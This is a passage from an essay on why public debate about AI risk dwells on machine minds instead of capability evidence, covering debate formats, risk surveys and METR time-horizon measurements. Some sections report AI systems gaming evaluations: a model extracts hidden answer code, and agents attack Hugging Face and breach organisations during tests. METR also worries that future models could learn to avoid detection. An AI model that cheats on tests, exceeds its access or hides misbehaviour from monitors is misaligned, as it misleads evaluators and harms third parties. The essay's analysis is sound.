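Believing what one's peers believe is often sensible. Ruth can't test AI systems herself, so she relies on people who do. She can reasonably follow them if they know more than she does, have judged well in the past and reached their views independently. If ten of her friends all took their opinion from the same blog post, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the post itself.

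Asking whether someone would change her mind if her whole group did doesn't show whether she holds her view just to fit in. She might follow the group because its shift suggested new evidence, as the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration probably would, but a person who cared only about fitting in would follow it too.

A more revealing case is when one trusted person leaves the group's position and the rest stay. Suppose Leila, a safety researcher whose judgement Ruth has relied on for years, spends a year testing AI systems and lowers her estimate from 10% to 2%. If Ruth trusts Leila for her knowledge, Ruth should lower her own estimate a little, or at least find out what Leila saw. If Ruth decides at once that Leila never understood the problem, her trust was more likely based on loyalty to the group.

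Ruth could reply that a surprising conclusion is itself a sign that Leila has made a mistake, and sometimes it is. She can check whether surprise is her real reason for doubt by imagining that Leila did the same tests and instead raised her estimate to 50%, which would be at least as surprising. If Ruth would have praised that report and sent it to her friends, surprise isn't what put her off the real one. Colin can do the same by imagining how he would react if an engineer he trusts became frightened.

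## Debate formats that reward winning the audience

Suppose Ruth and Colin continue their argument on a stage in front of 300 people. The motion is that AI threatens humanity, each speaker has three minutes, and the audience votes at the end. Ruth, speaking for the motion, says she thinks there is a 25% chance that testers will find dangerous autonomous capabilities by 2030, and that this would raise her estimate of the risk to 22%. Everyone laughs when Colin tells the audience, "Last week she told me it has no idea what a wall is. Now it's going to wipe us out?"

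Colin's joke took five seconds and has no bearing on Ruth's estimate. Ruth has a good reply, which is that a machine can do enormous damage without understanding walls. But to make it convincing, she needs to give an example and explain why people might fail to stop the machine, and she has twenty seconds left.

### Points that fit the time

A claim about machine minds works well in front of a debate audience because everyone understands it immediately and nobody can disprove it before the vote. Castanet's *Debaters, audience test AI's influence on the human experience* reports a Canadian debate on whether AI will enhance or diminish people's lives. One speaker, local company founder Bülent Uyaniker, said of AI, "It has no soul. It has no hidden ambitions." Researchers can look for hidden ambitions by watching what a system does when it seems to be unobserved, but they have no way to look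 for a soul. The two claims sound like a single fact when said together, and an opponent with a minute to answer can't settle either of them.

A conditional forecast is much harder to use in a debate. Listeners must remember two numbers and a date, and they may wait years to learn whether the forecast was accurate. A speaker who says what would change their mind also tells the opponent where to attack.

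Podcasts leave more room for forecasts. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, an episode of Doom Debates, Tegmark, an MIT professor, and Ball, a policy analyst, argued over whether to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. According to the chapter list in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, they spent about 14 minutes on how Tegmark thinks disaster could happen and about 15 on why their p(doom) differed. No chapter title from the 37th minute on mentions machine minds. But many people will see only a one-minute clip of a podcast, so guests have a reason to prepare a line for the clip. In a social media thread, every post has to make sense alone, and readers can share one without reading the next.

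### The Munk Debate on AI

On 22 June 2023, four AI researchers debated in Toronto whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute. Each debater had six minutes for an opening statement and three for a rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and short closing statements.

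Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds. The phone voting failed at the end. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made outline, says the moderator tried a show of hands, called a provisional draw and promised to email a ballot to all ticket buyers. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports an official swing of 3 points against the motion, which implies a final vote of about 64% to 36%. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives the swing as 4 points, and a figure of 6 also circulated.

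LeCun and Mitchell won a debate in which nearly two thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. Under the Munk rules, the winner is the side that gains votes between the two ballots. This stops the more popular side from winning before anyone has spoken, but it also puts that side at a disadvantage, because it has more votes to lose. If everyone in the hall had a 10% chance of switching sides, whatever the speakers said, the motion would lose 6.7 of its 67 points and gain 3.3 of the other side's 33. That would leave it with 63.6%, almost exactly the official result.

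The swing could also have come from who returned the emailed ballots, even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 for the motion and 330 against. If 335 of the supporters (50%) and 188 of the opponents (57%) returned the second ballot, all voting as before, the motion's share would fall from 67% to 64%.

Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but a 3-point swing doesn't show how many people did. If 13% had moved against the motion and 10% towards it, the swing would still have been 3 points, but 23% of the audience would have changed sides. To count everyone who switched, the organisers would have to match each person's second ballot with their first.

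The motion also set no threshold for what counts as a threat. In his closing statement, Tegmark told the audience they didn't need to be certain, because even a small chance of catastrophe is a threat. His opponents said they couldn't claim the chance was zero, but treated it as negligible. A listener who put the risk at 2% all evening could vote for the motion by Tegmark's standard and against it by theirs. Another listener whose estimate fell from 40% to 15% might vote for the motion both times, and the swing in votes would not reflect the change.

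### What the four debaters talked about

Questions about minds did not take up much of the evening, which counts against the idea that staged debates favour them. The outline divides the speeches and discussion into about fifty short topics, and only about three are mainly about whether machines understand, think or feel. Roughly half are about what AI will be able to do, what goals it will have and how people could control it. Most of the rest cover misuse, the benefits of AI, definitions and whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The outline is too crude for counting the minutes spent on each topic.

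The debaters also handled the mind questions better than Colin did, giving the audience both a claim about understanding and the main objection to it. Mitchell argued in her opening statement that a machine can't surpass people in every respect and still lack common sense. In her example, a machine asked to fix climate change would know that people didn't want it to get rid of humanity. This bears on risk because, if true, it would rule out one route to catastrophe. The other side later replied that greater intelligence doesn't make anyone care about people, and that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse.

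On another occasion, one debater said that AI systems can't think, feel or form their own goals. The reply was that programmers can give such a system goals by building software around it, and that it might then use deception to reach them. That moved the discussion from the machine's inner life to its behaviour.

Forecasts fared worse in the debate. Tegmark asked his opponents how likely it was that machines would replace most human tasks within 20 years, and what they planned to do about misaligned goals, malicious users and competition that leaves people powerless. Their side's answer on the overall risk was that it was quite low, though a precise probability was hard to give. The moderator introduced a definition of existential risk only after the opening statements and rebuttals. Much of the discussion relied on comparisons the audience could judge without knowing about AI. LeCun compared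 making AI safe to making jet engines safe, and others brought up waterfalls, a teapot in space and past fears of trains and jazz.

The Munk Debate is therefore good evidence that a staged debate leaves little room for forecasts, but it does little to show that speakers turn to questions about machine minds instead. All four speakers were scientists who knew one another's arguments, so less expert speakers might have debated differently. In the analysis by Koçak and colleagues, podcast guests with various backgrounds also seldom reached conclusions about machine consciousness.

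### Estimates in sealed envelopes

A more recent debate began with numbers. On 17 September 2026, Steven Bartlett's podcast The Diary of a CEO asked four guests whether AI could drive humanity extinct, and had each of them put an estimate in an envelope. Infobae's *Uno cree que la IA nos va a extinguir* (2026) reports their answers:

| Guest | First estimate | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | A guarantee, if anyone builds a general superintelligence | No new figure reported |
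| Nate Soares, president of MIRI | Much more than 10% | No new figure reported |
| Andrew McAfee, MIT researcher | About zero, a rounding error | Unchanged |
| Ed Zitron, critic of the technology industry | Zero | 1% |

Yampolskiy's and Zitron's answers don't contradict each other, though they look far apart. Yampolskiy said what would happen if someone built a superintelligence. Zitron said zero because he doesn't think the language models behind chatbots will lead to one. They could agree that a superintelligence would kill everyone and that language models will never become one. Bartlett would have learned more by asking each guest for both the chance that someone builds a superintelligence by a given date and the chance of extinction if they do.

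All four accepted that in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents had secretly coordinated during a cybersecurity test, and that about 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Zitron objected to saying that "AI" had done this. He blamed the companies and compared the situation to a chimpanzee with a gun. He and the worried guests then agreed that the companies were reckless, and Zitron called for cutting off their computing power.

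Zitron said 1% when Bartlett asked him for a number again. He explained that he was thinking of human error with chaotic software connected to critical infrastructure, not machines with a will of their own. He may have changed his mind during the debate, or he may have thought of a danger he hadn't counted when he wrote zero.

McAfee conceded that OpenAI had done a terrible job of containing its agents and that people, including him, had underestimated AI's progress for years, but he said his estimate hadn't moved. He said that for him to ask for regulation, an AI would have to take over Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco, run people over and resist every attempt to switch it off for a week or a month. Anyone could check whether this had happened. But this was his threshold for a policy, and he didn't say what his p(doom) would be afterwards.

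### A book talk at Harvard

Soares also took part in an event that measured how people's estimates changed. In March 2026 he spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

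Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who filled in anonymous surveys before and after the event. The surveys asked for the probability that AI will ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that nobody does much to impede the companies developing it. People chose one of seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average, using the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

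The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

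(One more person had heard nothing at all before the event.)

Estimates before the event did not differ significantly with familiarity, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more. The result for experts rests on two people out of ten and could easily be due to chance.

People with little background may have moved most because they were hearing good arguments for the first time, or because they are easier to persuade in either direction. A talk by an equally skilled sceptic would help to separate these explanations. If that talk lowered newcomers' estimates by 12 points, the Harvard result would be better evidence of how easily newcomers are persuaded than of the strength of the case for AI risk. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of genuine updating, but a persuasive speaker with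 a bad argument could have the same effect.

The study had no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. The researchers also didn't ask which arguments had changed people's minds.

Still, if the people who know least are the most likely to change their votes, speakers who want to win have good reason to aim at them, and a line about souls or walls requires no background. The well-informed listeners who could best judge a forecast about capabilities have mostly made up their minds.

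### Moral language and sharing

On social media, audiences reward posts by sharing them. In *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "greed", in more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional such word was associated with about 20% more retweets, mostly from people on the same political side.

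Later work suggests a smaller and less consistent effect. In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (2021), Burton, Cruz and Hahn looked for the effect in several sets of tweets and found it in only some. They also showed that the same method could link retweets to something as absurd as the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a tweet. Brady and Jay Van Bavel replied with a new replication and a pooled analysis of the available studies, which found an average increase in retweets of a little over 10% per moral-emotional word. Tweets with more of these words may also differ in other ways that make people share them, so these correlations don't show how much the words themselves contribute.

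None of this research was about AI, but it might apply. "They are torturing a mind and selling subscriptions to it" and "it's a shameful con, there's nobody in there" would probably both spread further than "my estimate would rise by 12 points if testers found self-replication". But someone can write just as angrily about danger without mentioning minds, by accusing companies of gambling with children's lives. The Diary of a CEO debate followed a widely noticed thread by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic. According to Infobae, he wrote that people building AI seriously believe it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. That prediction has a date but no probability or conditions. Moral language may therefore help explain why careful forecasts spread poorly, but not why people would argue about minds in particular.

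### In defence of arguing to win

The wish to persuade may be less of a problem than this suggests. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and judge others' arguments. If so, we should expect Ruth to find reasons for her own side easily and miss their weaknesses, but to be much better at finding the weaknesses in Colin's reasons.

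In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues had people explain their answers to logic problems and then judge explanations presented as other people's. One of these was actually the participant's own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own explanation, and they were more likely to do so when their answer had been wrong.

This gives groups an advantage, since each person can present one side and let the others find the faults. A well-known example is a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and you must decide which to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil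 found that only 9% of students solved a problem of this kind alone, but 75% of groups of five or six solved it.

The card problem has an answer that everyone accepts once somebody explains it, and the students had no reason to defend a wrong one. A forecast of extinction can't be proved that way, and a debater who accepts an opponent's good point on stage may lose the vote. The audience can judge the arguments but can't interrupt to ask what a speaker meant. People arguing in good faith may still disagree, as the adversarial collaboration showed.

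Audiences may also be harder to fool than critics of debates assume. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 debates in which a language model, Llama 3.1, argued against 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each debate. The model scored higher on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most measures of substance. It won only 51.2% of the debates, which suggests that polish alone didn't win the raters over. The raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they thought had won, but they may have named that side the winner because it had just convinced them.

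### Formats that ask different questions

Organisers could start by having the speakers find out where they disagree. When Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving at a conference in August 2026, they took turns stating beliefs that the other might reject. The listener held a hand near the floor for a small disagreement or up high for a large one. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began with how hard it will be to align AI systems that surpass people, and later discussed in depth how people might supervise such systems. This method finds large disagreements, but those aren't always cruxes. Ruth and Colin would both have raised their hands high for "the chatbot thinks". If they had then been asked whether the answer would change their estimates, they would have taken it off the list.

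Another option is to split the motion into separate claims. At a live event in June 2026, Shapira (2026) defended three in turn against audience members: that godlike AI is coming soon, that people won't manage to align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a deadly outcome. A challenger had to attack one of these claims, so a remark about souls would need some connection to timing, alignment or what happens afterwards. But the audience voted on when to replace the challenger, which gave challengers a reason to be entertaining.

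Organisers could also change the final vote. Before and after the debate, they could ask everyone how likely the outcome in question is by a stated date, then match each person's two answers and publish how many people moved in each direction. They could ask the speakers for conditional estimates, and credit them for admitting a good point instead of for swinging the audience. Speakers could still appeal to newcomers, but a joke that won a cheer without changing anyone's estimate would no longer help them win.

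Some evidence suggests that a format without a winner can change opinions. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues reported on more than 500 American voters who spent a long weekend discussing five political issues in moderated groups. Compared with a control group, their policy views moved closer together and they became less hostile to the other party. But the weekend combined balanced briefings, moderators, expert panels and a lot of time, so the study can't show which of these mattered, and AI risk wasn't one of the issues. The adversarial collaboration on AI shows that people can spend weeks on empirical questions when the format requires it. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned speakers to different formats and measured how much time they spend on minds versus capabilities.

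The easiest change would be for the moderator to ask each speaker, before the debate starts, whether their estimate would change if AI turned out to understand what it says. Ruth would have answered no, and the audience would have known before Colin's joke that her case didn't depend on whether the chatbot understands walls. Colin could then have used his three minutes to explain why he expects people to switch a dangerous machine off in time.

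## Why empirical questions draw less attention

To explain why people would switch off a dangerous machine in time, Colin would first have to find out how much current systems can do without supervision. Anyone can answer "does it think?" without preparation. The question "how long a task can it complete unaided?" sounds just as simple, but Colin would need most of an evening to understand the figures METR publishes on it.

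### 11 hours, 71 hours or 270

METR's 50% time horizon measures how long humans need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

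To see why, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails the other three. The table's second column gives its success rate on these invented tasks under each scoring rule, and the last two columns give METR's actual results for Sol.

| How cheating counts | Success rate in the invented example | METR's estimate for Sol | 95% confidence interval |
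|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 4 of 10 (40%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 7 of 10 (70%) | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three estimates robust. The widest interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

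Colin would need to know several other things before he could have an opinion on these figures:

- The hours measure how long the work takes a person. AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so 11.3 hours is not how long Sol can work alone.
- The people METR timed were skilled professionals, but they were new to the project. Someone who already knew it would often be faster.
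- The tasks were mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer could mark the answers. In a list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) puts time horizons 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that depend on reading a screen.
- METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. Two of the three estimates for Sol are above that limit.
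- Equal multiples aren't equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The "50%" needs explaining too. METR fits a curve to each system's results, using a method that METR (2026) sets out in a post on its modelling assumptions. In simplified form, for a task that takes a person *t* hours:

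chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The 50% time horizon is *h*, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 11.3 hours and β is 0.7, the system has an 85% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 29% chance of completing a 40-hour one. So it will fail at some short tasks and complete some very long ones.

After all this, Colin still wouldn't know how dangerous Sol is. METR judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. But METR's own estimates were too uncertain, so it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Even people who know the measure well disagree about where the trend is leading. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR's researchers gave answers from less than 1% to around 10% when asked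 how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, would start this year.

### The reactor and the bicycle shed

In 1957, C. Northcote Parkinson described an imaginary committee that has to approve the plans for a nuclear power plant. Its members spend most of their time on minor matters, such as what materials to use for the staff bicycle shed, and neglect the design of the plant. Few of them understand reactors, but everyone can picture a shed. Parkinson's claim that organisations give disproportionate weight to trivial issues became known as the law of triviality.

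The question "Does it think?" resembles the bike shed only in that everyone feels able to discuss it, which Graham also noticed about religion and politics. The question is not trivial, and it may be harder than any question about reactors. Time horizons are more like the reactor, because a newcomer who discusses them will probably make a mistake that someone else can point out.

This explains what people talk about better than it explains why they think the danger depends on those topics. But someone who has heard ten arguments about machine minds and none about time horizons could easily assume that the experts' disagreement is about minds.

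People do make the effort when they have something to gain. Investors study METR's results closely because a change in the trend could affect the value of their shares. If Colin spent an evening reading, he would gain only a better argument with Ruth.

### Ranges and conditions

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models, but Lee couldn't tell whether progress had sped up. A claim that AI doubled its ability in two months makes a better headline than a claim that it improved by an amount nobody can measure precisely.

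Conditional findings are even harder to fit into a headline. METR was reassured that Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. A report of good behaviour could be good or bad news, depending on how well the monitoring works.

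Questions about minds are as hard to answer simply as empirical questions, and the AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues also answered them with probabilities. But in conversation people feel free to answer them with "of course it doesn't", because no test can prove them wrong.

### A model that cheats

It is easier to tell a story about a model that cheats than about a confidence interval, and two of three headlines about GPT-5.6 Sol's results focused on the cheating. These were Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The third, eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), focused on the measurement.

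Three headlines can't show which approach attracts more readers. All three articles went on to report the jump from 11.3 hours to over 270, so the story about cheating may have led people to read a figure they would otherwise have skipped.

The word "cheating" may have given readers the wrong idea. METR defines cheating by behaviour, as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. Readers may instead picture a student who knows the rules and enjoys breaking them. The discussion can then turn to whether Sol meant to deceive anyone, although a safety tester would first want to know how often it breaks rules and whether clearer instructions stop it.

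### Evidence that companies hold

Colin can open a chatbot and collect as much evidence as he likes on whether it seems to think, but evidence about the most capable systems is much harder to get. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies themselves.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff for about 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that this makes METR's work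 harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to decide how far to trust METR while seeing little of its evidence.

METR's evaluation of Sol had similar limits. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

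Missing data can itself become the subject of an argument. People argued about the Anthropic report despite its secrecy, and Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, describes a "cascade of reaction online". Some prominent people in AI safety said the findings made them feel physically ill, while sceptics complained that the redactions left too little evidence.

### Results that go out of date

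According to Lee, in March 2023 GPT-4 could complete tasks that took a programmer 4 minutes, in August 2025 GPT-5 could complete 3-hour tasks, and six months later Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. To find a system's limit, METR needs some tasks that the system can't do, and it was running out of them. In May 2026, METR added the warning about measurements above 16 hours to its website.

The title of METR's November update describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found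 none of the designs useful.

People may reasonably prefer to learn something that will last. Someone who learned about Searle's Chinese room in 1980 can still use it in an argument today, but someone who spent an evening on time horizons in June would have needed another to catch up by the end of November.

Journalists, though, benefit when measurements of AI capabilities go out of date, because each new model gives them a new figure to report, while there is rarely news about whether machines think. We might therefore expect many people to see headlines about AI capabilities but few to learn enough to understand them.

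### What studies of the news have counted

All five explanations assume that empirical questions get less attention than questions about minds. The available counts of news coverage don't settle whether this is true. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to identify and classify the harms in 31,252 articles that 115 news sites in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common overall. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use.

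Another content analysis, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), found that the share of coverage about existential risks was highest in European and Middle Eastern outlets, at only 9%. In one region, 50.9% of coverage dealt with societal risks and 6.7% with existential ones. So most news about AI risk isn't about extinction, and time horizons compete for attention with stories about jobs and fake images as well as conscious machines.

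These categories don't separate stories about machine minds from stories about evaluations and safeguards, which is the comparison that matters here. Counts of what people say in long discussions are evidence against the claim that empirical questions draw less attention, since machine minds were rarely the main topic in either the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed or the Munk Debate. The claim is therefore a hypothesis, and it may be true of conversations at home and in comment sections but false of newspapers.

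Researchers could test whether empirical questions draw less attention by taking a random sample of articles from 2026 about the dangers of AI and recording whether each one is about the system's mind, its test results or its safeguards. They would also need to know how long people spent reading each article and how often they shared it, because editors might publish few articles about evaluations even though readers like them, or many that nobody finishes.

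### The chart that everyone shared

The best counterexample is METR's chart, which plots the time horizons of successive AI models against their release dates. A New York Times article carried by The Indian Express says no other AI data has captured the public's attention in the same way. Witkin, who thinks the chart reveals almost nothing of substance, writes in *Against the METR graph* that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have reposted it "to death".

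The chart is popular partly because people can see a line going up without reading the research behind it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that many people took the chart as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. Optimists have used it to argue that AGI is close, and worried people have used it to argue that disaster is close, although it doesn't measure how close either one is.

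This fits the idea that empirical results spread when someone removes the ranges and conditions. But almost any counterexample could be explained away like this, since every popular chart simplifies something. The explanation would be more convincing if an experiment showed that people share the chart less when it includes the confidence intervals.

Specialists also disagree about how well the chart reflects real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI systems handling much shorter tasks than the chart suggests, because real work is messier than METR's tests. Anyone using the chart to estimate risk therefore has to understand that dispute as well.

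### The incidents of summer 2026

Soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. These incidents had victims and a sequence of events, which evaluation reports usually lack. Other AI news still mentioned them months later. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an article about METR's November report, refers to "multiple high-profile hacking incidents" and says the world is grappling with the security risks of autonomous agents.

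Much of the coverage seems to have been about what the agents did. AFP's headline about Hugging Face gave the number of agents that took part, and Anadolu Agency's headline about Anthropic gave the number of organisations its models had breached. Fortune called the Hugging Face incident a "rogue AI attack", which could mean that the agents escaped human control or that they had a will of their own. These are only a few headlines, and a full count might show a different pattern.

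It can be sensible to ask what the agents "wanted" when assessing risk. METR investigated the July attack and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Knowing that would help predict what similar agents will do in another test, whether or not the agents in the attack felt any desire.

Talking about what AI systems want also has a drawback, Gebru and Bender argue in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' getting closer?"), published in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. They say that calling a model "runaway" shifts blame from the company to its product, and that the hacking incidents were really security failures. Their complaint about blame is fair, since a company chooses how to test its models and how well to contain them. But poor security and capable agents could both have contributed. Learning that the barriers were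 weak would lower some people's estimates of what the agents can do while raising their estimates of how careless the companies are.

### Attention for its own sake

Someone might object that questions about machine minds deserve all the attention they get. People have wondered about the nature of thought for thousands of years, and if AI systems can suffer, how we treat them matters whether or not they are dangerous. And because consciousness is a separate subject from AI safety, reading about one doesn't mean neglecting the other.

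A count of articles about consciousness would not show that people are paying attention to the wrong thing, because that depends on what the writers conclude. One writer might ask whether a chatbot can feel pain and conclude that its makers should treat it more carefully. Another might conclude that it feels nothing and tell readers not to worry about extinction. Only the second writer uses the question to judge risk, and doing so requires an argument.

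Curiosity about whether chatbots think doesn't always draw attention away from what they can do, and may lead someone to read about that too. The two questions compete when people have a decision to make and little time. If a parliamentary committee has one hour to decide whether a company's safeguards are good enough for it to release a new model, the committee should spend that hour on the test results and hold another session on whether the model can suffer.

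## Do beliefs about AI minds cause risk estimates or justify them?

A writer may argue that chatbots feel nothing and that readers can therefore stop worrying about extinction. His article would be the same whether he stopped worrying because he decided that chatbots have no minds, or had never worried and came up with "it feels nothing" when somebody asked him why.

Under attribute substitution, the belief about the machine's mind comes first and the risk estimate follows, as it did for Hanna. Under the rival explanation, identity-protective cognition, the belief can come last. Someone whose friends all dismiss AI risk may dismiss it too, and only then adopt "it's just autocomplete" as a reason.

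### Two people at 3%

Two hypothetical people, Maya and Viktor, both put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Both say the risk is low because AI doesn't really think. Each sees a 10% chance of being wrong about that and estimates the risk at 21% if AI does think and 1% if it doesn't.

Suppose Maya and Viktor both learn for certain that AI thinks. Maya's estimate rises to 21%, so her belief about the machine's mind was keeping her estimate low. Viktor stays at 3%. He says that thinking was never really the point and gives a new reason for feeling safe, which is that people can always unplug a machine.

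The same thing can happen to people who are worried. Ingrid puts the risk at 30% and says this is because AI really thinks. If she learns that it doesn't, she may lower her estimate, or she may stay at 30% and say that a machine that can't think can't be reasoned with.

Asking for conditional estimates doesn't distinguish Maya from Viktor, because both sincerely answer 21% and 1%. The method relies on people to predict how they would react, and Viktor predicts wrongly. How often people make his mistake depends on how well they know their own reasons.

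### Stockings and an irritating accent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people often don't know what causes their judgments. In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

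Another of their studies is closer to Viktor's case. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act cold and intolerant. Those who saw the cold version disliked him more, and most of them found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating. They said that these features had made them dislike him. But the features were the same in both versions, so the students' dislike of him had made the features irritating. They had reversed cause and effect, and Viktor does the same if his feeling of safety produced his confidence that AI doesn't think.

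Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions were no better than their participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused a decision, which is different from knowing how they made it. A shopper could correctly report that she compared all four pairs and liked the last one best, without knowing why. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help Viktor, because he is wrong about what caused his estimate.

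Newer research suggests that people understand their own choices better than older studies implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine ways, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes, and then say how much each feature had mattered to them. In the first study of homes, their answers closely matched the weights that a computer model estimated from their choices, with an average correlation of 0.80. For films it was 0.57. Observers who had seen all of a participant's choices judged that participant's weights less accurately than the participant did. Morris and colleagues also criticise many older studies for assuming that everyone combines features in the same way.

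Viktor could probably say how much a kitchen matters to him. But when he estimates the risk of extinction, he has no list of nine features to consider, and he doesn't make a hundred such estimates in a row. So we can't tell from the stockings or the kitchens how well he knows his reasons for estimating 3%.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

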